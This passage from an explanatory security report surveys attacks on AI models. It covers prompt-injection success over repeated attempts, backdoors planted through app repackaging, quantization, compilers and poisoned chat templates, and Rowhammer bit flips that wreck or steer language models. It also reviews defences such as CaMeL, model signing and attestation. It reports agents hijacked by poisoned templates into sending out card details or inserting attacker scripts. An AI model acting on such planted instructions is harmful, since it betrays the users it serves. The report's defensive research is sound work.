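
A success rate of 1% sounds safe, but many attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

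1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers the chance of success over 100 attempts to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is still 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off. With the 4.7% rate for Opus 4.5, it predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. (The 63% matches the example above by coincidence.) The formula probably overshoots here because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If half of them had a success rate of 9.4% and the other half were impossible to attack, the average would still be 4.7%, but the attacker's success rate would never exceed 50%. The formula can also predict too low a rate if the attacker learns from each failure.

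An attacker can try an attack once on each of many people instead of repeatedly on one. If an altered recording hijacks 1% of the assistants that process it, and a million people ask their assistants to summarize it, one upload produces about 10,000 victims. Blocking an account after several failed attacks won't help, because the attacker doesn't have to contact the victims' assistants.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

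The simplest limits on what an agent can read or do are often the most reliable. The Ghostcommit attack could steal a project's passwords only because the coding agent could read the file that held them. An agent that summarizes web pages doesn't need to send email, and without an email tool it can't email anything to an attacker, whatever the page contains.

But many agents are useful because they can read untrusted content and then act. Their developers can have the software ask the user to approve important actions, a step that was switched off in the Trail of Bits calendar theft. Confirmation works best when the surrounding software displays the real recipient and attachment, since a fooled model might misdescribe what it is about to do. People stop reading the requests if they come every minute, which makes confirmation a poor defence for agents that need frequent approval.

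CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it can go. Suppose a user asks an agent to find an address in some meeting notes and send a report to it. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and sends the report. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address. CaMeL labels the address as coming from the notes and checks it against a policy before sending the report.

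An instruction in the notes to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program has no step for deleting files and the model that read the instruction can't add one. An attacker can still get the second model to return the wrong address. The report then goes to that address unless the policy forbids sending reports to addresses found in the notes.

This design suits tasks that the model can plan in advance. It works less well for an agent that works from the screen, because the next click usually depends on what the last one opened. If the planning model receives the new screenshot, the attacker can influence the plan again.

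In the evidence-carrying agents of Zhang and colleagues (2026), the model can look at the screen, but its description of what it sees isn't enough to authorize an action. When the model proposes an action, the software looks up the conditions that must be met. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the user must have intended the content, and the attachment must be allowed. Separate programs check these conditions using the text in the screenshot, the page's code, and the accessibility data that browsers provide for screen readers. Each program issues a certificate that records what it found, where, with what confidence, and whether the source is trusted. The software then applies fixed rules, without using a language model, to allow the action, block it, or ask the user.

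The researchers also give an upper limit on how often a false belief can get an action approved:

chance of wrongful approval ≤ missing check + software flaw + sum of the checkers' errors

For example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the developers forgot to require an important check, a 0.1% chance that an action can bypass the rules, and one false claim that its checker would wrongly certify 2% of the time. The chance of wrongful approval is then at most 3.1%. These percentages are invented, but a developer can measure each one, unlike the vague risk that a model will treat something false as true.

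In early tests, 15% of attacks on the checkers got an unsafe action past the rules. After the team made four fixes, none of 1,700 attempts did. One fix detects letters from different alphabets that look alike, and another cross-checks the source of text on a page. Removing a single fix let some kinds of attack through up to 100% of the time. The full system carried out no unsafe actions in 200 complete tasks and 120 browser tasks. The team tested its fixes against the same kinds of attack it had designed them to stop, so a determined outsider would probably find a new attack that works.

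The drawback is extra caution. When the researchers replaced perfect certificates with those from real checking programs on 500 items, the rules became stricter in 117 cases and looser in none. In at least some of these cases, a user would face an unnecessary question or refusal. Developers also have to list the required facts for every tool. The researchers' automated process initially found only 46% of these facts, and reached 100% for 12 tools after repairs and an expert's approval.

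This approach is weakest on pictures. A web page gives the software several sources to compare, and an attacker has to fool all of them. If one checker wrongly accepts 5% of false facts and another 4%, and their errors are independent, both accept the same false fact only 0.2% of the time. When the researchers turned off this comparison, 40% of attacks that relied on a false belief succeeded. A photographed invoice has no page code or accessibility data, so its account number exists only in the pixels, and the software can't check it against anything else in the file. To check it, the software would need an outside record, such as the account number the user paid last time.

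## How can a model file be altered before or after it reaches a device?

The attacks so far changed a model's input. An attacker who can edit the model's file doesn't need to craft a new picture or recording each time, because the edit affects every later use. Changing a single number can be enough. In 2024, Flores, Lin and Reyes, of the security company Trend Micro, changed one bias, a fixed amount that a model adds to a score, in an image classifier. If a classifier gives a photo 9 points for "red panda" and 2 for "goldfish", adding 100 to the goldfish score makes goldfish win, whatever the photo shows. The altered model answered "goldfish" every time. The researchers also changed the answers without changing the weights, by editing the text file that lists the animals' names.

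### From the maker to the device

| Step | What happens | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The maker sets the weights | The training data or the weights themselves |
| Conversion | Software translates the model into a format for the device, and a compiler may speed it up | The model's structure, or weights that exploit the compiler's rounding |
| Quantization | Someone, often not the maker, rounds the weights | The weights beforehand, so that rounding brings out a hidden behaviour |
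| Packaging | Someone bundles the weights with labels, settings and templates | Any of these extra parts |
| Download | The device or app fetches the bundle | The whole bundle, if nothing checks where it came from |
| Storage | The file sits on the device | The file, if the attacker can write to it |
| Loading | Software reads the file into memory, sometimes with add-ons | The add-ons, or commands hidden in the file |

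RAND's *Model Manipulation* notes that attackers can also get in through an insider or with stolen login details. Changing the weights once they are in memory takes different methods, which the next section covers.

Apple's own models reach an iPhone inside the operating system or as separate downloads from Apple. Open language models usually go through more parties before they reach a device. Their makers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers quantize them and upload the results. Most of these uploads use GGUF, a format that packs the weights and settings into one file. The model-sharing site Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

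A model file can also be vulnerable while it downloads. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (2026) found 12,975 cryptographic mistakes in 507 apps, including unencrypted connections and failures to check a server's name. Such mistakes could let someone on the same network swap a file in transit, but the study didn't count how many models were at risk.

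### DeepPayload

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a certain trigger appears. Early methods for adding one required training the model, which is difficult with the frozen, compiled models inside phone apps. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, left the original network alone and added a bypass from its input to its output. The bypass contains a small network, trained in advance to spot an object such as a red warning icon, and a switch:

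output = m × attacker's answer + (1 − m) × original answer

If the object is in the picture, m is 1 and the model outputs the attacker's answer. Otherwise, m is 0 and the app works as usual. The researchers used arithmetic because neural networks have no "if" statement.

Researchers searched 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 with models in formats they could attack. In 54 of these apps, they replaced the model with a backdoored one and the app still ran. Of those 54, 21 had more than 100,000 downloads. With the backdoored model, one app that reads out banknotes for blind people identified a €20 note with a handwritten mark as 500 Hungarian forints, which is less than €2.

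Of the 62 failures, 34 happened because the app detected the repackaging. The other 28 came from gaps in the researchers' tool, such as unsupported file formats, so a more thorough attacker might have reached up to 82 of the 116 apps.

The detector's overall accuracy was 93.5%, a figure that includes photos without a trigger, though the paper reports it as how often the trigger worked. The detector found the warning icon in 89.3% of the photos that contained it, and a handwritten sign in only 58.1%. The backdoor lowered the accuracy of five standard models by at most 1.4 percentage points.

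An attacker using this method also has to get people to install the altered app, which can't carry the original developer's signature. MITRE (2021) added the attack that October as a case study in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

### How many models are still unprotected?

*THEMIS* (2025) repeated the search on 63,121 Google Play apps and found 403 with models in TFLite, a common format for phones. These apps contained 1,345 unencrypted models and only 21 encrypted ones. The true share of encrypted models may be higher, because the search relied on keywords and file names and would miss a well-hidden model. Encryption gave little protection, since the researchers extracted 19 of the 21 encrypted models.

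THEMIS is a tool that alters a model to add a watermark, which lets the developer recognize a stolen copy by showing it a secret pattern that produces a particular wrong answer. Technically, the watermark is a backdoor with a good purpose. THEMIS worked in 327 of the 403 apps (81%), which kept running normally with the altered model. One was a skin cancer app with over 100,000 downloads and an encrypted model. This result suggests that altering an app's model was still easy in 2025. DeepPayload had succeeded in 47% of its apps, but it was a different tool used on different apps, so the higher rate for THEMIS doesn't show that protection has got worse.

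Apple's own models are just as easy to read but much harder to alter. Besides the 16-byte edit described in the first section, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* reports a 64-byte change to a model that predicts whether a user will engage with a widget. The change flipped every prediction tested. The paper also reports finding nothing that checked the weights when a model loaded.

But these tests took place on a virtual iPhone from which the researchers had removed Apple's restrictions. Apple keeps system files on a sealed volume, which the device checks against a signed version at startup and doesn't allow anyone to change while it runs. On an ordinary iPhone, even an attacker with full administrator rights couldn't have made these edits. On the test device, a restart restored the original predictions. Changes would survive a restart only if the attacker also controlled the startup process. Readable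 weights in Apple's system models therefore mainly help people who want to copy or study them.

Sometimes a phone's owner wants to alter a model on it. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted the model from SafetyCore, an Android service that detects sensitive images, and manipulated it to bypass detection. A parent may want this filter on a child's phone, but the child may have access to the phone and a reason to bypass the filter.

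### Harmful only after quantization

Many different weights round to the same number, so a model can be clean when someone tests it and harmful once compressed. Suppose a device stores weights to the nearest tenth. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Now take a toy model that writes insecure code if its four weights add up to more than 1.1:

| Version | Each weight | Sum | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
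| Attacker's draft | 0.32 | 1.28 | Insecure |
| Published model | 0.26 | 1.04 | Secure |
| Either one after rounding | 0.3 | 1.2 | Insecure |

Anyone who tests the published model finds nothing wrong. A volunteer then quantizes it honestly and uploads a harmful file.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, did this with real language models and GGUF. They first trained a model to misbehave and estimated how far each weight could move without changing its quantized value. They then trained the bad behaviour away while keeping every weight within its range, so the full-precision model lost the behaviour but its quantized version largely kept it.

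GGUF's most popular quantization methods make the second step harder than in the toy example. The software chooses a scale for a whole block of weights to minimize total error, so changing one weight can affect how others in the block are rounded. Because the researchers couldn't compute exact ranges, they let each weight move only between its original value and the value a device would recover after quantization. They also froze the weights with the most influence on the scales, which left about 75% to 82% of the weights free to change.

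The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a separate attack for each of five quantization types.

| Measure | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.7% to 100% | 13.5% to 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% to 1.7% | 21.7% to 29.3% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% to 0.7% | 48.5% to 86.9% |

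At full precision, the attacked model wrote more secure code than the original, so a developer comparing the two might well choose the attacked one. The attack could also target nine quantization types at once with a single model, though the results were somewhat weaker for most of them. In another test, an attacked version of a small Qwen model complied with 8.0% of harmful requests at full precision and 93.7% after quantization.

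The attack carried over only partly to other quantization methods. With HQQ and GPTQ, the quantized model still wrote insecure code, but it mentioned McDonald's in only about 1% of answers.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them brought code security back to the original level, presumably because the noise pushed many weights over a rounding boundary. But the best amount of noise for one model was ten times the best amount for another, and too much made the model worse. A simpler precaution is to test the quantized file instead of the original. That should catch the attacks in the table, which need no trigger and affect a large share of answers, but it might not catch a quantized model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase.

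### Harmful only after compiling

Compilers also change a model's arithmetic slightly by rearranging calculations to save time. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the result. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 would round to 101.

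In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that these differences are tiny in real compilers. Outputs changed by less than a millionth, and none of the predictions they sampled changed. They then built models that amplify such differences when a trigger is present. Before compiling, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compiling with official, unmodified software, the trigger worked 100% of the time, while predictions for ordinary inputs stayed the same. The main experiments covered six models and three compilers.

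The researchers also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face. For 31 of them, they found patterns that nobody had planted but that could make the compiled model give a different answer from the original. These patterns work on inputs for which the model's top two answers are almost tied, so a tiny change can decide between them. This makes them much less useful to an attacker than a planted backdoor.

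### Tampering outside the weights

A chat template is a short program that arranges a conversation in the format a model expects, with markers for each speaker. It runs before every reply. Fogel and colleagues showed that an attacker can edit the template in a GGUF file so that it adds a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. The model receives this instruction in the same position as its operator's rules. The attack doesn't change the model's weights.

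The researchers tested 18 models. When the hidden instruction called for subtle mistakes, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. With the same template but no trigger, accuracy hardly changed. In a test with a shopping agent, the trigger was a card payment form. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase normally. In another test, a coding agent secretly added the attacker's script to a web app after a developer asked it to make the app "production ready".

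Defences against prompt injection mostly failed because they look for instructions in messages and documents, not in the template. One defence cut the attack's success rate on a small Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack.

Fogel's team uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, where they passed all of the site's security scans, and later removed the files. But a template, unlike weights, is readable text, so a developer can compare it with the one the model's maker published. Companies often customize their templates, so a difference isn't proof of an attack. However, the site's GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a platform to review them all.

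An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing its main file. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full update covers about 16.8 million weights. A common kind of adapter replaces that update with two tables of 4,096 by 8 numbers, or 65,536 numbers in total. This makes adapters easy to share, but checking the main file cannot show how the model will behave with an adapter added.

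Some model files can run commands as they load. The best-known example is pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding data, which can include starting a program. Loading a malicious pickle file can therefore give an attacker control of the computer before the model produces any output. Formats that store only numbers and simple settings avoid this problem, unless the software that reads them has a flaw. For example, in 2024 a bug in a popular program for running GGUF files let a malicious chat template execute code, until the developers restricted what templates could do.

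Model weights can also store a program without running it. In an experiment, *MalModel* (2024) hid malware in the models of 24 of 58 Google Play apps.

### What the defences prove

| Defence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one the hash came from | Who made the file, unless the hash comes from a trusted source |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved exactly these bytes | Whether the model was clean, and whether it is the current version |
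| Rollback protection | The model isn't older than the device's recorded minimum | Whether a newer version exists |
| Encrypted storage | Only someone with the key can read the stored file | What happens once the device decrypts it |
| Secure enclave | Other software on the device can't easily read or change the running model | Whether the model was already harmful when it was loaded |
| Attestation | Which model or software the device has loaded | Whether that model is safe, and anything the hardware didn't measure |

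A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one bias in a model gives a completely different hash. But if a website offers both the model and its hash, an attacker who breaks into the site can replace both. A signature solves this because creating one requires a private key that the attacker doesn't have.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard way to sign models. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software lists every file in the model's folder with its hash, so one signature can cover them all. Developers can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, which ties a signature to an online identity and, as *Sentry* (2025) describes, records it in a log. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first stable version in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed all the models it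 publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

A signature on a model helps only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies sign models, but that the servers downloading them still don't check the signatures automatically. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works even when the weights are signed, because it changes a template or settings file that the signature doesn't cover. Signing and checking the whole bundle would stop this attack, but developers of open models rarely do so because they treat templates as something to edit.

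Even a signature over the whole bundle doesn't show that the model was clean when its maker signed it. According to Google (2025), signing is meant to let users verify that they have exactly the model its developers created. The signature is just as valid if those developers were malicious or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Red Hat lists dataset poisoning among the attacks that signing helps to prevent, but signing can only stop someone from swapping in a poisoned dataset or model after signing.

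Quantization makes this worse because it changes the file, so the maker's signature no longer matches. The title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) sums up the problem. A volunteer can sign the quantized version, but that only shows who uploaded it. A user could repeat the quantization from the signed original and compare the hashes. This would reveal any tampering by the volunteer, but not the attack by Egashira and colleagues, in which the volunteer quantizes the model correctly.

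An old version of a model keeps its valid signature after a newer version fixes a flaw. Suppose version 7 of a door camera's model fixes a bug that made it miss people in striped shirts. A burglar who can install files on the camera could reinstall version 5, and it would pass the signature check. Rollback protection prevents this by storing in hardware a minimum version number that can only increase. Once that number reaches 7, the camera rejects version 5. The maker has to raise the number with each security fix, and a camera that never receives version 7 will keep accepting version 5.

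Encryption and enclaves mainly keep models secret. An enclave is a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the device, and *TZ-LLM* runs a language model inside one so that people can't copy the weights. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found a similar emphasis in their review, where half of the defence papers dealt with model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. They also note that researchers have repeatedly found ways around this kind of isolation. An enclave can make tampering harder too, but it gives a backdoored model the same protection as a clean one.

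Attestation lets a remote server check what a device has loaded. The server sends the device a random number, and the device's hardware signs a reply containing that number and hashes of the loaded files. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old reply. If the hashes cover the model but not its template or adapter, the server will miss changes to those. Attestation is also less useful for an offline app, which can't contact the server.

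Fairly basic protection would stop several of the attacks above. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* says that checking a model's hash each time it loads would have caught all of the paper's weight edits with little overhead. An attacker who controls the whole device could also disable the check, but that would take more than a 16-byte edit.

### Which kinds have real attackers used?

Attackers have used unsafe file formats to deliver malicious code. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites reports from two security companies, JFrog in 2024 and ReversingLabs in 2025, of malicious models on Hugging Face. The "silent backdoor" in JFrog's report was code that gave an attacker access to the victim's computer, rather than a change to the model's answers. This is ordinary malware in a new kind of file, and it is simpler for a criminal than changing how a model behaves.

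Researchers developed DeepPayload and the template, quantization and compiler attacks described here. Real cases could be hard to spot. When Li and colleagues submitted their backdoored apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, none of the programs flagged them. Hugging Face's scanners didn't check templates for malicious instructions, and a backdoor with a rare trigger may never activate in front of anyone who would report it. However, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a review of security for AI on phones, that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions about how apps use their models. Poisoned templates are probably the most likely to appear next, because an attacker needs only a few lines of text and an account on a model-sharing site.

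## How can flipped memory bits break a running model?

Checking a model's signature when it loads can't reveal later changes to the weights in the device's memory. An attacker who runs a program on the same machine can sometimes change a few weights, even without permission to write to that part of memory, by flipping bits, the ones and zeros that make up each stored number. A language model with eight billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, and in one set of simulations, flipping a single bit made such a model useless.

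### How hammering flips a bit

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the charge leaks. To preserve the data, the memory refreshes every row of cells, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Reading data activates the whole row that holds it, which slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells leak faster. Rowhammer exploits this by activating the same rows repeatedly. If a nearby cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips.

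Memory has become easier to hammer as manufacturers have packed its cells closer together. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite tests in which a flip took 139,000 activations in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, 10,000 in the newer DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones. On the graphics card they attacked, a flip took at least 12,300 activations. Their program could make nearly 500,000 activations in one refresh cycle, although it had to spread them over many rows to get past the card's protection.

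Only some cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip. The attacker therefore tests their own memory for weak cells, gets the system to put the victim's data in the same place, and then hammers the nearby rows. An attack that needs one particular bit to flip will fail if no weak cell is in the right position to hold that bit.

### What one bit is worth

The damage depends on how the computer stores the number. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. Apart from the sign and a few special cases, its value is:

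(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent is 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the exponent's top bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the number becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change 0.5 by only 0.00000006.

An integer has no exponent, so a flip can't move it nearly as far. The 8-bit integer 3 is 00000011. Its top bit counts for −128, so flipping it gives 3 − 128 = −125. With the scale of 0.02 from the first section's quantization example, the weight would change by 2.56. That is a big error for one weight, but a layer adds up the effects of many weights, and the others are still correct.

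Quantized models also store some values, including biases, as 32-bit integers. Flipping bit 30 of a bias, the second-highest bit, changes it by 2^30, or about a billion steps.

| Stored number | Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float, 0.5 | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 8-bit integer, 3 | Top bit | −125 |
| 32-bit integer, 200 | Bit 30 | 1,073,742,024 |

### Searching for the most damaging bits

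Early attackers searched for the best bits to flip. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, trace this method to a 2019 attack by Rakin and colleagues. That attack uses the gradient to estimate which flip would raise the model's loss most, flips that bit, and repeats the search on the damaged model. This resembles computing an adversarial perturbation, except that the attacker changes the weights and can change only one bit at a time. The method needed 28 flips on average on ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

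The 2019 attack chose bits without considering whether a real memory chip could flip them. DeepHammer (2020) limited the search to bits that could flip and carried out the attack with Rowhammer. PrisonBreak (2024) used the idea to jailbreak language models with at most 25 flips. All three attacks require the model's weights, some test data, and the ability to flip exactly the bits the search chose.

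### Hammering graphics memory

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which often use a different type of memory from ordinary computers. GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues hammered four sections of the memory on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also offer, and only eight bits flipped.

They used four of these bits against five older image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two lined up with a weight's top exponent bit, where a flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. Either of these flips cut the classifiers' average accuracy from 71.26% to below 0.1%. The other two lined up with the fraction and did almost no damage. Each result is the worst of 50 attempts on different weights, but with one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were usually enough.

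The attack assumes that the attacker and victim take turns on the same GPU and that its error correction is off. The researchers found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the RTX 3080 and the A100, which is a data-centre card with a different type of memory.

Three more attacks on graphics memory followed in April 2026. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that one of them, GeForge, produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an "RTX 6000". These attacks mainly target the tables a GPU uses to track its memory, because corrupting a table can give the attacker access to all users' data. GeForge and another of the three, GPUBreach, could take over the whole computer. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers also used GPUBreach to reduce the accuracy of AI models.

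Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found a way to hammer the target rows much harder than the decoy rows that divert the memory's protection. They produced about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards. They describe this as 500 to 23,500 times more than earlier attacks, but the upper figures compare their most vulnerable card, an A5000, with earlier results on an A6000. On the A6000, the increase is about 150 to 7,200 times. The attack produced no flips on the cards they tested with GDDR6X, HBM or newer GDDR6 memory.

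### What a few flips can do to a language model

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) looked for single bits that could ruin a language model if flipped. They avoided flips that produce extremely large numbers, since these can crash the program and are easy to detect. A changed weight had to stay within the range of the other weights in its layer. For example, in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, 0.5 could change to −0.5 but not to 32,768. They ranked the possible flips by multiplying the weight's gradient by the largest change the rule allowed, then tested the top 100.

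The researchers attacked seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, using a multiple-choice exam and a test that asks whether a film review is positive. When they could change any weight, including those that stay in floating point after quantization, a single flip made every model less accurate than random guessing. When they could change only the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the rest took three to seven. Accuracy often fell to zero, where random answers would have scored 25% or 50%, so many of the models had presumably stopped giving usable answers. The search took about 18 minutes for the largest model. The researchers made these flips in software, so the results show how fragile the models are, but not how easily an attacker could flip those particular bits in memory.

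The same team developed a more selective attack in *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026). They choose each bit to move the model towards a false answer while limiting damage to its performance on unrelated material. On three language models, 3 to 14 flips changed the answers to two questions, about the first US president and the world's highest mountain. One model answered William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, and Mount Chimborazo. Making it answer with the unrelated names "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips.

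After four flips, the 8-bit version of that model still scored 81% on school maths problems and 48% on trivia questions. The results table doesn't include scores from before the attack, so it's hard to tell how much accuracy the model lost. The researchers report flipping the bits in real DDR3 memory on an old desktop computer, but give no separate results for that test. Two questions are also very few to support a claim about precise control.

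A third kind of attack makes a model keep writing. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. They found that certain experts were especially active when the model was about to end its answer. Flipping three bits per expert in the router's numbers made the router less likely to pick those experts, so the model often kept writing, and a customer who pays by the token would pay more.

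On a news classification task, the broader version of the attack increased average output by 131% for Phi-3.5-MoE, 556% for GPT-OSS-20B and 2,510% for Mixtral, enough to turn a ten-token answer into one of 261 tokens. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had the largest increase, at 46,400%, but its accuracy fell from 81% to 16%, which users would notice. Mixtral's accuracy fell only from 84% to 80%. The paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off by hand. Lin, Zheng and colleagues simulated all the flips and acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate the attack on hardware.

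Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, make the boldest claim about real attacks. They report a remote attack on GGUF models that flipped a chosen bit in as little as 31.7 seconds and cut accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. Calling the attack "remote" is a little misleading, because the attacker must first get a program running on the victim's machine, as in the other Rowhammer attacks.

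### CoarseHammer: attacking what quantization leaves out

Quantization can help protect a model because it limits how far one flip can move a weight. Abumandour and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which random flips could badly damage a floating-point image classifier, but quantizing it to 8 bits eliminated the vulnerable weights. Their own attack, CoarseHammer, gets around this protection by targeting the few numbers that developers don't quantize.

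Developers have good reasons to leave these numbers in high precision. Multiplying two 8-bit integers can give a result above 16,000, and a layer may add up hundreds of these products, so the device needs a 32-bit integer to hold the sum. Keeping the biases at 32 bits lets the device add them directly to that sum and avoids rounding errors, which would shift every output that uses the bias. In language models, the high-precision numbers include the normalization weights, which rescale the vectors inside the model. Quantizing all of these numbers would save little space, since they made up less than 0.04% of the stored bits in the four language models the researchers tested and between 0.2% and 9.7% in six smaller image and sound models.

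Flips in these numbers cause most of the damage because a single flip can change a number greatly, and each number affects many later calculations. Suppose one step of a bias is worth 0.001. Flipping bit 30 changes the bias by more than a million. The layer then limits its output to the highest or lowest value that 8 bits can represent, and it passes that same value to later layers whatever the picture shows.

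In ResNet18, an image classifier, flipping one random bit in the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while flipping one in the quantized weights had a median effect of zero. The median high-precision flip changed 54% of the values inside the network by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in the quantized weights.

CoarseHammer accepts a flip anywhere in the high-precision blocks, so the attacker doesn't have to search for the best bit. Finding these blocks requires only the model's architecture, not its weights, gradients or test data. The attack can also survive fine-tuning, which changes the values of the numbers but not their precision. When the researchers kept training six models during the attack, four fell to the level of guessing in every run. The other two, ResNet18 and ResNet50, did so in only 92% and 44% of runs, because the training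 repaired some of the damage.

#### When every chosen bit flips

The researchers first assumed ideal placement, meaning every bit the attacker picked would flip. They allowed up to 32 flips for the image and sound models and 64 for the language models. Depending on the model, 81.5% to 100% of runs reduced accuracy to the level of guessing or below. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips. Language models generally needed more because their high-precision numbers are floating-point, and many flips land harmlessly in the fraction. When the researchers instead spread 64 flips at random across all of a language model's bits, at most 12.5% of runs succeeded.

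#### When few bits can flip

Accepting any flip in a whole block makes a huge difference when weak cells are rare. Suppose only one bit in 100 million can flip, and the attacker has tested one gigabyte of memory. That gives 262,144 pages, the small blocks in which the system hands out memory. The chance that at least one page has a weak cell where the attacker needs it is:

1 − (1 − 0.00000001)^(262,144 × number of useful positions)

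An attack that can use only one position has about a 0.26% chance of success, but the chance rises to 99.5% if any of 2,000 positions will work. For the six smaller models, the researchers calculated chances of 94.8% to nearly 100%. An attack that needed 28 exact bits would have a chance of about 2 in 10^113.

One flip may not ruin the model, so the researchers also simulated complete attacks on memory with this few weak cells. CoarseHammer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing in up to 84% of runs, depending on the model. DeepHammer, B3FA and the 2019 attack never did.

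#### In real memory

Finally, the researchers ran the attack on an Intel server with ordinary DDR4 memory and its built-in Rowhammer protection. As the model loaded, a separate program without special privileges steered parts of it onto weak memory cells, then hammered the nearby rows. The table shows median accuracy over repeated loads. The guessing column shows the score from always choosing the most common answer.

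| Model | Task | Before | Guessing | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | Classify images | 78.0% | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| ResNet18 | Classify images | 95.9% | 11.2% | 10.1% |
| ResNet50 | Classify images | 96.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| DenseNet121 | Classify images | 82.2% | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| MobileNetV1 | Detect people in images | 85.4% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| DS-CNN | Recognize spoken commands | 92.0% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
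| Llama-3.2-3B | Answer exam questions | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer exam questions | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answer exam questions | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Phi-4-Mini | Answer exam questions | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Each attack took 24 to 32 seconds. Stray flips crashed the image and sound models in fewer than 3% of runs and never crashed the language models.

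This is strong evidence that the attack works outside a simulation, although the server's memory was easier to attack than the worst case above. It had 37.4 weak bits per million, over 3,700 times the rate in the simulation with the fewest weak cells. The attack also flipped about 125 to 130 useful bits in each language model, many more than the 24 one might expect from the ideal test.

An attacker needs a program running on the same machine as the model, knowledge of the model's architecture, and memory that they can hammer. The architectures of open models are public, and researchers have worked out those of closed models from traces such as timing. The high-precision numbers must also be in main memory, because the attack can't reach memory on the chip, where some AI chips may keep them. Even then, CoarseHammer can only wreck the model's accuracy, whereas TFL lets the attacker choose the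 answers.

### Defences

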